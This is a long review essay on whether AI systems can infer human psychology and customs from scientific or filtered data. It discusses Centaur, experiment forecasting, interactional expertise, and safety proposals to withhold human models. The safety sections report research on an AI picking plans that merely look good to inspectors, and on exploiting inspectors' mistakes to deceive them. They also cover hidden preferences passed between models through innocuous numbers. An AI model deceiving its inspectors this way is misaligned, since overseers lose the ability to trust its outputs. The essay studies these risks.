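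The researchers also tested Galactica for stereotypes using CrowS-Pairs, which contains 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped, and the score is how often the model assigns that sentence the higher probability. A model with no bias either way would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, compared with 67.2% for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT. Taylor and colleagues think Galactica's score is probably lower because scientific text contains fewer stereotypes.

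A low score doesn't show whether a model lacks social knowledge. A model that had never encountered a stereotype could score 50%, and so could one that knew the stereotype but gave it no weight. A system may need to know what people assume about older workers to predict how an employer will treat an older applicant. Galactica scored 69.0% on stereotypes about age, slightly higher than the other two models. This may be partly because medical papers often describe old people as patients, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

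Galactica could also state some idiosyncratic facts, such as that Kota Kinabalu is the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah. Taylor and colleagues attribute this kind of knowledge to sources like Wikipedia, so it isn't evidence that a model could learn the same facts from physics papers.

### Educational text

Many later developers have filtered the web for educational pages instead of restricting a model to science. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, tested one such filter, FineWeb-Edu, by training billion-parameter models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. The filter raised scores on a set of hard school science questions from 34.0% to 42.3%. It lowered scores on Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, from 49.9% to 47.9%.

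A two-point drop could easily be chance on a test with one or two thousand questions. Guessing among Social IQa's three answers would score 33%, so both models had learned something about people, though not much. The filter also keeps educational pages about history and psychology, so the result is weak evidence about how a model trained without social science would perform.

Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mixture of topics that best suited particular tests. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the search favoured science, followed by history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and a lot of tutorials. This suggests that models learn everyday knowledge largely from writing about everyday life.

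Textbooks can also contain a lot of social knowledge. Microsoft trained phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, largely on synthetic textbooks that covered daily activities and theory of mind as well as science. It scored higher on Social IQa than a Llama 2 model about five times its size. The language model that wrote the textbooks had also learned from human text, so the result doesn't show that a model can gain social knowledge from non-social data.

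### Choices from a theory

Psychologists also have theories that predict choices nobody has made yet, and a system can learn from those predictions. Suppose someone can take either £3 for certain or an 80% chance of £4. The gamble is worth £3.20 on average, but most people offered this kind of choice take the certain money.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), David Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST, an existing psychological model, to predict how often people would choose each option in a large set of computer-generated gambles. They trained a neural network on these predictions, then on a smaller number of real human choices. When human data were scarce, this network predicted new choices significantly better than one trained only on the human choices, and it needed less training on them. It also beat the previous best results on two public benchmarks.

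Yang and colleagues gave their model of human cooks a similar head start, but based it on skilled play. Bourgin's network started from a theory of how people depart from the best choice, so it needed less correction from the human data.

Although no person made the artificial choices, they still contained information from people, because psychologists built BEAST to reproduce known quirks in human gambling and fitted it to experimental data. A stricter test would generate the choices from a theory that needs no experimental data, perhaps a resource-rational one, and then count how many human choices the network still needed.

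### Centaur

Centaur depends much more heavily on experimental records. Binz and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments that they had written out in plain English. The collection covers 160 experiments, with over 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices.

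The extra training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The researchers then tested Centaur on participants whose records they had kept out of the training data. For each choice, the penalty was −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untuned model. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64% (e^(−0.44)), while the untuned model gave it about 56% (e^(−0.58)). Centaur also outperformed the specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment.

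Centaur's advantage over the untuned Llama model extended to some unfamiliar tasks. Centaur still made better predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to flying carpets, and when they gave participants three options instead of two. It also predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better, although Psych-101 contained no experiments of that kind. So Centaur learned more from the records than the answers to particular tasks. But it could read the new instructions because Llama had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. The experiment therefore shows what a model can gain from records after training on text, but not what it could learn from records alone.

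Critics have questioned how much psychology Centaur learned. When it predicts a participant's choice, its input normally includes that participant's earlier choices. It takes very little understanding to predict that someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again. In 2025 Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play through experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices instead of a participant's, and its behaviour diverged systematically from people's.

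Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, reported that Centaur could repeat back up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people can repeat back about seven. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model on experiments needs to examine its training data carefully. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a good prediction reflects a general ability or a close match with the training data.

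A reasonable defence of Centaur is that a system can predict people without behaving like them, so it doesn't have to think like a person to be useful. This doesn't fully address Namazova's result, because when a system predicts the behaviour of someone new, it has no earlier choices to rely on and has to work from the situation alone.

### Forecasting experiments

Forecasts of whole experiments avoid this problem because the model is given no participants' answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. For each experiment, GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would respond to the different versions of the survey. The forecast was the difference between the simulated groups' responses.

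GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain it.

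But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which correlation doesn't penalise. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is twice the real effect. GPT-4's correlations were also lower for 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but there too it was comparable to pooled experts.

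*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) directly tests newer models on the size of effects. Vivalt gave the models plans that economists had registered before their results came out, and compared the forecasts with papers released after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't search the web. She had 862 forecasts from the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, covering 21 papers. Half were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, where a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people.

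Many economic treatments have small effects, so even a crude guess can come close. Always guessing the average effect from the other papers would give a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always guessing that average and 0.040 for always guessing zero. The models also tended to give wider ranges for the effects that were harder to predict.

These forecasts rely on human knowledge in two ways. The models were trained on general text, and the economists' plans may reveal what experts expect. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer, and her checks accounted for the possibility that some plans contained results from pilot studies. It remains unclear how well a model trained only on physics, or only on psychology papers, would forecast.

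Good forecasts of averages can also hide gaps. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments well but had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues against trusting simulated people just because their answers look realistic. Even if 60% of real voters and 60% of simulated ones support a tax, an advertisement might persuade many of the real voters and none of the simulated ones.

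### Narrow samples and failed replications

A system that learned psychology from journals would mostly learn about people in rich Western countries. In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett found that 96% of the participants in six leading American journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Many were university students. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is also skewed towards Western, educated participants.

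A system trained on such a narrow sample could mistake a convention for general psychology. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Students in Los Angeles offered 48% on average. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found an average offer of 26%, which the other player almost always accepted. A system trained only on the student results might conclude that all humans insist on something close to an even split.

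Many published findings are also wrong or exaggerated. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which ten are true. Their experiments detect half of the true ones, giving five correct positive results. If 5% of the false ideas also appear to work by chance, that adds 4.5 incorrect ones. If only the positive results are published, almost half the findings an AI system reads would be false, and it couldn't discover this by counting the failures.

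The problem also occurs in practice. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. The results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. A later project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. It confirmed 13, and the effects were on average about half as large as in the original papers.

GPT-4 may have overestimated effects partly because its training data included exaggerated ones, although simulated participants whose answers are too similar could produce the same error. Raw records help with exaggeration because a system can reanalyse them, including the parts left out of published papers. They don't help with narrow samples, since reanalysing data from students in Los Angeles won't reveal what the Machiguenga do. A system that also learned from replications and cross-cultural studies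 could correct some of these mistakes, as human readers do.

### What scientists know but don't publish

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, thinks reading papers isn't enough even to understand science. He and Robert Evans distinguish knowledge of the primary literature from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its members do without being able to do the work. People gain it by talking with practitioners for a long time.

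Collins gives the example, among others, of a paper Weber published in the 1990s that claimed a link between his detections and gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider it looks like any other physics paper, but the specialists had stopped taking Weber's claims seriously and ignored it. In an interview with Anecdote, Collins said that anyone who wants to know what counts as secure knowledge in such a field has to become part of the group.

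*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has a certain ability or experience and one who is pretending to have it. Colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People with normal vision were much worse at pretending to be colour-blind, because few had talked much with colour-blind people about how they see.

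Collins also played the game himself. In the mid-2000s, nine gravitational-wave physicists compared his answers with those of a fellow physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. In a later version, described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he answered eight technical questions and scored close to the specialists, and markedly better than other sociologists and than physicists from other fields.

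If Collins is right, a system that had read only papers should do well on published results and badly on what specialists take for granted. The evidence supports the first prediction. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that when researchers at University College London asked models and neuroscientists to predict the outcomes of neuroscience studies, the models were right 81.4% of the time and the experts 63.4%. A model specialised in neuroscience reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. All these models had also read general text, but the experts had talked far more with other neuroscientists and still did worse.

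The part about specialists' opinions is less certain, because the literature as a whole contains clues that a single paper doesn't. A system that reads every other paper can detect that nobody cites Weber's late paper, if that's the case. Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica on 1,869 passages with a citation removed, and it named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search method. Smaller versions were more biased towards famous papers. So a model can learn something about a paper's standing without talking to anyone, though citations don't show whether physicists ignored a paper because it was wrong, dull or hard to find.

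The colour-blind players also show how much a system could learn from talk about experiences it has never had, provided the talk covers those experiences. The players grew up hearing about ripe tomatoes, traffic lights and clothes that clash. A system that had read every paper on optics would know the wavelength of red light but might not know that a bright red tie could cause offence at a funeral.

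## What happens when knowledge is withheld from training

Some AI safety researchers think a very capable system would be safer without a human model, meaning an internal representation of how people think, value or behave. The obvious way to prevent one from forming is to leave information about people out of the training data. Whether this works depends on how much the system can infer about people from the remaining data.

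### The case for leaving people out

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant described an AI system that designs a transport network for a new city. Its developers try it on invented cities and inspect the plans to decide whether to trust it with the real one. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have picked a plan because the plan looks good, so the developers learn little from seeing that it looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers, and whose high mark then shows skill at passing exams more than knowledge of the subject.

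Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that one plan in ten is good, that good plans always pass inspection, and that 5% of bad plans pass too. A plan that passes is then good with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

If the system has learned what inspectors like, and half of its bad plans pass, the probability falls to 18%, even though the inspectors are equally careful in both cases.

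Withholding knowledge of people from a system doesn't entirely remove the problem. When inspectors reject a plan, engineers change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the inspectors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not throughout the system's search for a plan.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. Accidentally reversing the goal of a puzzle-solving system will make it fail to solve puzzles, but the same error in a system that satisfies human preferences may make it work to frustrate them. A good model of people would also help a faulty system deceive its inspectors by predicting their mistakes. More speculatively, they suggest that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts goal-seeking creatures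 might develop a goal-seeking part of its own. They think human models add only a little to this last risk.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, included a version of the idea in a 2020 survey of proposals for safe advanced AI. His STEM AI would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. As well as restricting the data, its developers would use tools for inspecting its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything beyond those problems.

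### Objections, and a design that keeps people in

In a discussion with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, argued that avoiding human models means giving up human oversight of how a system thinks. If a system is trained to produce reasoning that people rate highly, the ratings are data about those people, and the system will tend to learn which arguments they find convincing. Developers could keep the ratings out of training, but then they could use them only to discard a bad system, not to correct it.

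Shah thought success was much less likely with very little human modelling than with good oversight. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant replied that both risks deserve some work, and that far fewer people were working on how to avoid human models.

A system that knows nothing about people might also be hard to use, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves. Even if the system could prove any theorem, someone would still have to turn "make the city pleasant to live in" into a mathematical problem, and such translations usually leave out things people care about. A transport-planning system without a human model wouldn't know that passengers dislike changing trains. An engineer could add a penalty for each change, but that penalty would be a small human model. Medicine would be harder, since the evidence on whether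 a painkiller works is largely what patients say.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans almost the opposite design. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system that would predict everything from the motion of particles to human behaviour. It would learn from human writing, but its developers would first attach a source to each claim. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model might start to repeat them. The Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who make those statements, so the labels would add to its social knowledge.

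LawZero wants to make the system safe by preventing it from having goals. Training would reward accurate predictions regardless of their effects, so the system would have no incentive to steer events. The developers would withhold some social knowledge from users, but not from the model, by preventing the public from asking how people or other agents would behave. One advantage over a STEM AI is that the system could judge whether another AI's plan would harm someone. But Fornasiere and colleagues say much work remains, including finding a reliable way to train the system on questions about the effects of its own answers.

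### Traces in scientific data

A STEM AI would also see some evidence about people, no matter how carefully its developers chose the problems. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. This evidence can be as strong as the lane directions in a driving map, but most of it is much weaker.

A reasoner that knew some biology might correctly guess from the base-ten numerals in a physics table that the people who wrote it had ten fingers. But the Maya counted in twenties and the Babylonians in sixties, and they also had ten fingers. The reasoner also couldn't tell from the digits how people say them. Parisians call 80 "four twenties", while some Swiss speakers of French use a single word.

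Units of measurement can reveal some history. Light travels exactly 299,792,458 metres in a second, because that is now how scientists define the metre. An AI system could infer that people had settled on the length of the metre earlier and wanted to keep it, since anyone starting from scratch would have chosen a rounder number. If it also knew the size of the Earth, it might notice that the distance from the pole to the equator is almost exactly 10 million metres, and correctly guess that the metre was originally based on that distance. It couldn't infer that the metre dates from the French Revolution, or that Americans still measure roads in miles.

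Names in code often reveal what programmers assumed. Suppose a program refuses to save a customer's record unless the fields "first_name" and "last_name" are both filled in. Someone who reads English can infer that the programmer expected every customer to have two names, in that order, but many Indonesians have only one name, and Hungarians put the family name first. A learner that doesn't know English could infer much less, perhaps only that two short pieces of text usually appear together.

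The choice of problems is also evidence about people. Engineers commonly design footbridges to carry about 500 kg per square metre. From this, a reasoner could infer that the users are fairly heavy, that they sometimes gather in crowds, and that someone wants to keep them from falling. It might overestimate how closely they usually stand, because engineers plan for unusually dense crowds. It couldn't infer which side people keep to when they pass each other.

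These examples reveal more about bodies and purposes than about customs. They also show that a reader can learn a lot or almost nothing from the same trace, depending on what the reader already knows.

### Working out a fact that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model could combine many weak hints into a fact. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, received extra training on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by codes. In one example, "City 50337" was 16,900 km from Sydney. Each place had about 5,000 examples, with some random error in the distances, and none used a known city within 2,000 km of that place.

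When asked for the real names of the five places, such as Paris for City 50337, without being shown the distances again, the models gave the right city 56% of the time. They gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models did this without writing out any reasoning.

However, the models had already read about Paris and its food, so the new data only had to link a code to a city they knew. Picking one city out of a thousand would take about ten bits of information. A learner that knew no geography and saw only the distance between every pair of cities could work out how the cities lie on a globe, although it couldn't tell the true layout from its mirror image. It would not discover their names, languages or dishes, because the distances don't depend on them.

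In another experiment, which required less knowledge of the world, the researchers trained models on individual tosses of biased coins, then asked how likely each coin was to land heads. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. The models' answers were often inaccurate, but the researchers could use the probabilities they gave to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4. Similarly, a model that had read thousands of accounts of single journeys might learn roughly how often drivers give way, even if no document stated the figure.

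The models did much worse when they had to identify an unnamed pair of mathematical functions from a mixture of their outputs. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did consistently better than GPT-3.5, and both are now very old, so these results are better evidence that models can make such inferences than of the limits of this ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later.

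Withholding a convention from training requires removing more than the sentences that state it. If a developer deleted every statement that British drivers keep left, the remaining text would still mention steering wheels on the right, bus doors on the left and tourists who look the wrong way before crossing. A model that had learned how these details relate to driving on the left in Japan or Australia could probably infer the British rule.

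### Preferences hidden in numbers

Data written by a language model can contain traces of the model's traits that no human reader would notice. In 2025 researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a bias towards a particular animal. The teacher then responded to unrelated requests, such as a request for ten whole numbers below 100. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a second model trained on these numbers often picks up the teacher's trait or a related one. This can happen even after a filter removes every explicit reference to the animal.

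Researchers disagree about whether the two models have to be near-copies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start training from the same random settings. It says the bias changes the teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, so only a model with very similar internal connections can trace the change back to the animal. This would explain why shuffling the numbers removes the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting settings, training text, sizes and architectures. These experiments are stronger evidence than the theoretical argument because they varied the conditions directly, although similar models may still transfer traits more easily.

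The effect could be a problem for a STEM AI if a general language model wrote its physics exercises. A filter might find nothing social in exercises about springs and pulleys, even though the model that wrote them had learned from people. However, the second model in these experiments already knew what animals were. Training on the numbers changed which animal it favoured, but the experiments don't show that a model could learn what an animal is from numbers alone. They give more reason to worry about hidden preferences than about hidden knowledge of society.

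### Removing a subject

Early language models sometimes seemed to know things that their developers had filtered out. OpenAI removed non-English pages from the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, but users could still get some basic French out of it. The filter judged whole pages, so it left in short French passages on English pages, and GPT-2 learned from those. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of an English writer who breaks into French to say that he isn't an imbecile. OpenAI found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text.

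Later researchers removed subjects more thoroughly and measured what the models still knew. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the training data. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage to put harmless documents back. All the models saw the same total amount of text.

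The researchers then asked harmless questions about closely related biology. In one version of the test, the model chose from four answers shown together. In the other, it judged how probable each answer was without seeing the rest. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Training data | Answers shown together | Answers judged separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
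| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models judged each answer separately, they showed no sign of having recovered the missing knowledge from related material. They scored above chance when they saw the answers together, but they may have been guessing well rather than inferring something from the remaining biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, and three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of the version that showed the answers together, though some easily guessed questions may remain.

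Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores either. The models could still answer well when given a passage that contained the answer, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to understand them.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from the training data but keep the rest of biology. Their classifier judged each token instead of each document, so an article about growing vegetables could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep everything else. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and compared how well those trained on filtered and unfiltered data predicted medical text.

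The largest model trained without the medical tokens was only as good at this as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead raised that figure to about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. One filtered model, asked about a medical condition, replied that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other sciences.

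In these experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, although larger models might be expected to learn more from a few hints. The largest was still tiny compared with today's leading systems, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn from the few examples that slip past the filter. Their classifier also looks for text about medicine, so it could miss other text that improves a model's medical ability without mentioning the subject.

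The models trained on filtered data could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as those trained on unfiltered data. They were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They seem to have detected that the subject was unfamiliar without having learned its content.

The models that identified Paris had an easier task than the models in the filtering experiments. Only one small fact was missing from their training data, which contained thousands of hints about it, and they had already learned everything else they needed. The filtering experiments removed many facts, along with much of the text that might have hinted at them. A model can probably recover a withheld fact if enough of the remaining data depend on it and the model has already learned how they depend on it.

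### Why social knowledge may be harder to remove

Neither of these teams removed social text, and their results may not carry over to it, partly because there is so much of it. A blocklist could catch most of the relevant biology by removing one document in twelve, but evidence about what people want and how they behave appears in novels, news reports, recipes and product complaints. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would leave very little to train on, while a looser one would probably leave most of general psychology in the data.

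Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues, whose results differed, suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. Rathi and Radford note that models trained on less toxic text also get worse at recognising it. An insult can consist entirely of ordinary words in the wrong context, whereas medicine has its own vocabulary. Even so, Rathi and Radford expect that their method could be extended to broad character traits.

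Much social knowledge is hard to withhold by filtering. "Could you open the window?" is a request, although it has the form of a question about ability, and a filter can't remove that knowledge by removing the word "could". Idiosyncratic facts should be easier to withhold. If a developer deleted every document that mentions Kolkata, the model would have little chance of guessing the name. Conventions probably fall somewhere in between, because explicit statements of a rule are easy to find but hints about it are scattered across the data.

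Removing only some of the knowledge could also leave a system with a bad model of humans instead of none. Kumar and Garrabrant think that developers who use human models at all should do it very well. The social equivalent of the answer about bone cysts might be a system that has learned that people apologise but not when.

### Models that stop at a date

A cut-off date is a simpler way to withhold social knowledge, because it removes all later customs at once and needs no classifier to recognise them. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained historical models called Ranke-4B, including one trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. Developers of such models have to watch for later text in the training data, such as a modern introduction in a reprint of an old book.

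Sweden's switch to driving on the right would make a good test case. A model trained on text up to 1950 could read that Swedes drove on the left. It might also learn that people in neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right, and that most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. It could reasonably conclude that Sweden might switch one day, but it couldn't work out that the switch would come on 3 September 1967, twelve years after Swedish voters had rejected the idea by a large majority.

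Some later customs may be easier to predict than others. A model that knew only the manners of 1913 but was told how a smartphone works might guess that people would find it rude to read one at dinner, since reading letters at the table was already bad manners. It would have more trouble predicting that some people would think it rude to phone a friend without sending a message first. A test question would have to describe the device without hinting at the custom.

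GPT-4 has already passed a version of this test for survey experiments, predicting results that became public only after its training data ended. Those results came from the same society and nearly the same period as the training data. A model whose training data ended in 1913 would face a much harder test, but that data would still include centuries of writing about people. Its successes would show how far new customs follow from old ones, but not whether anyone could derive them from physics.
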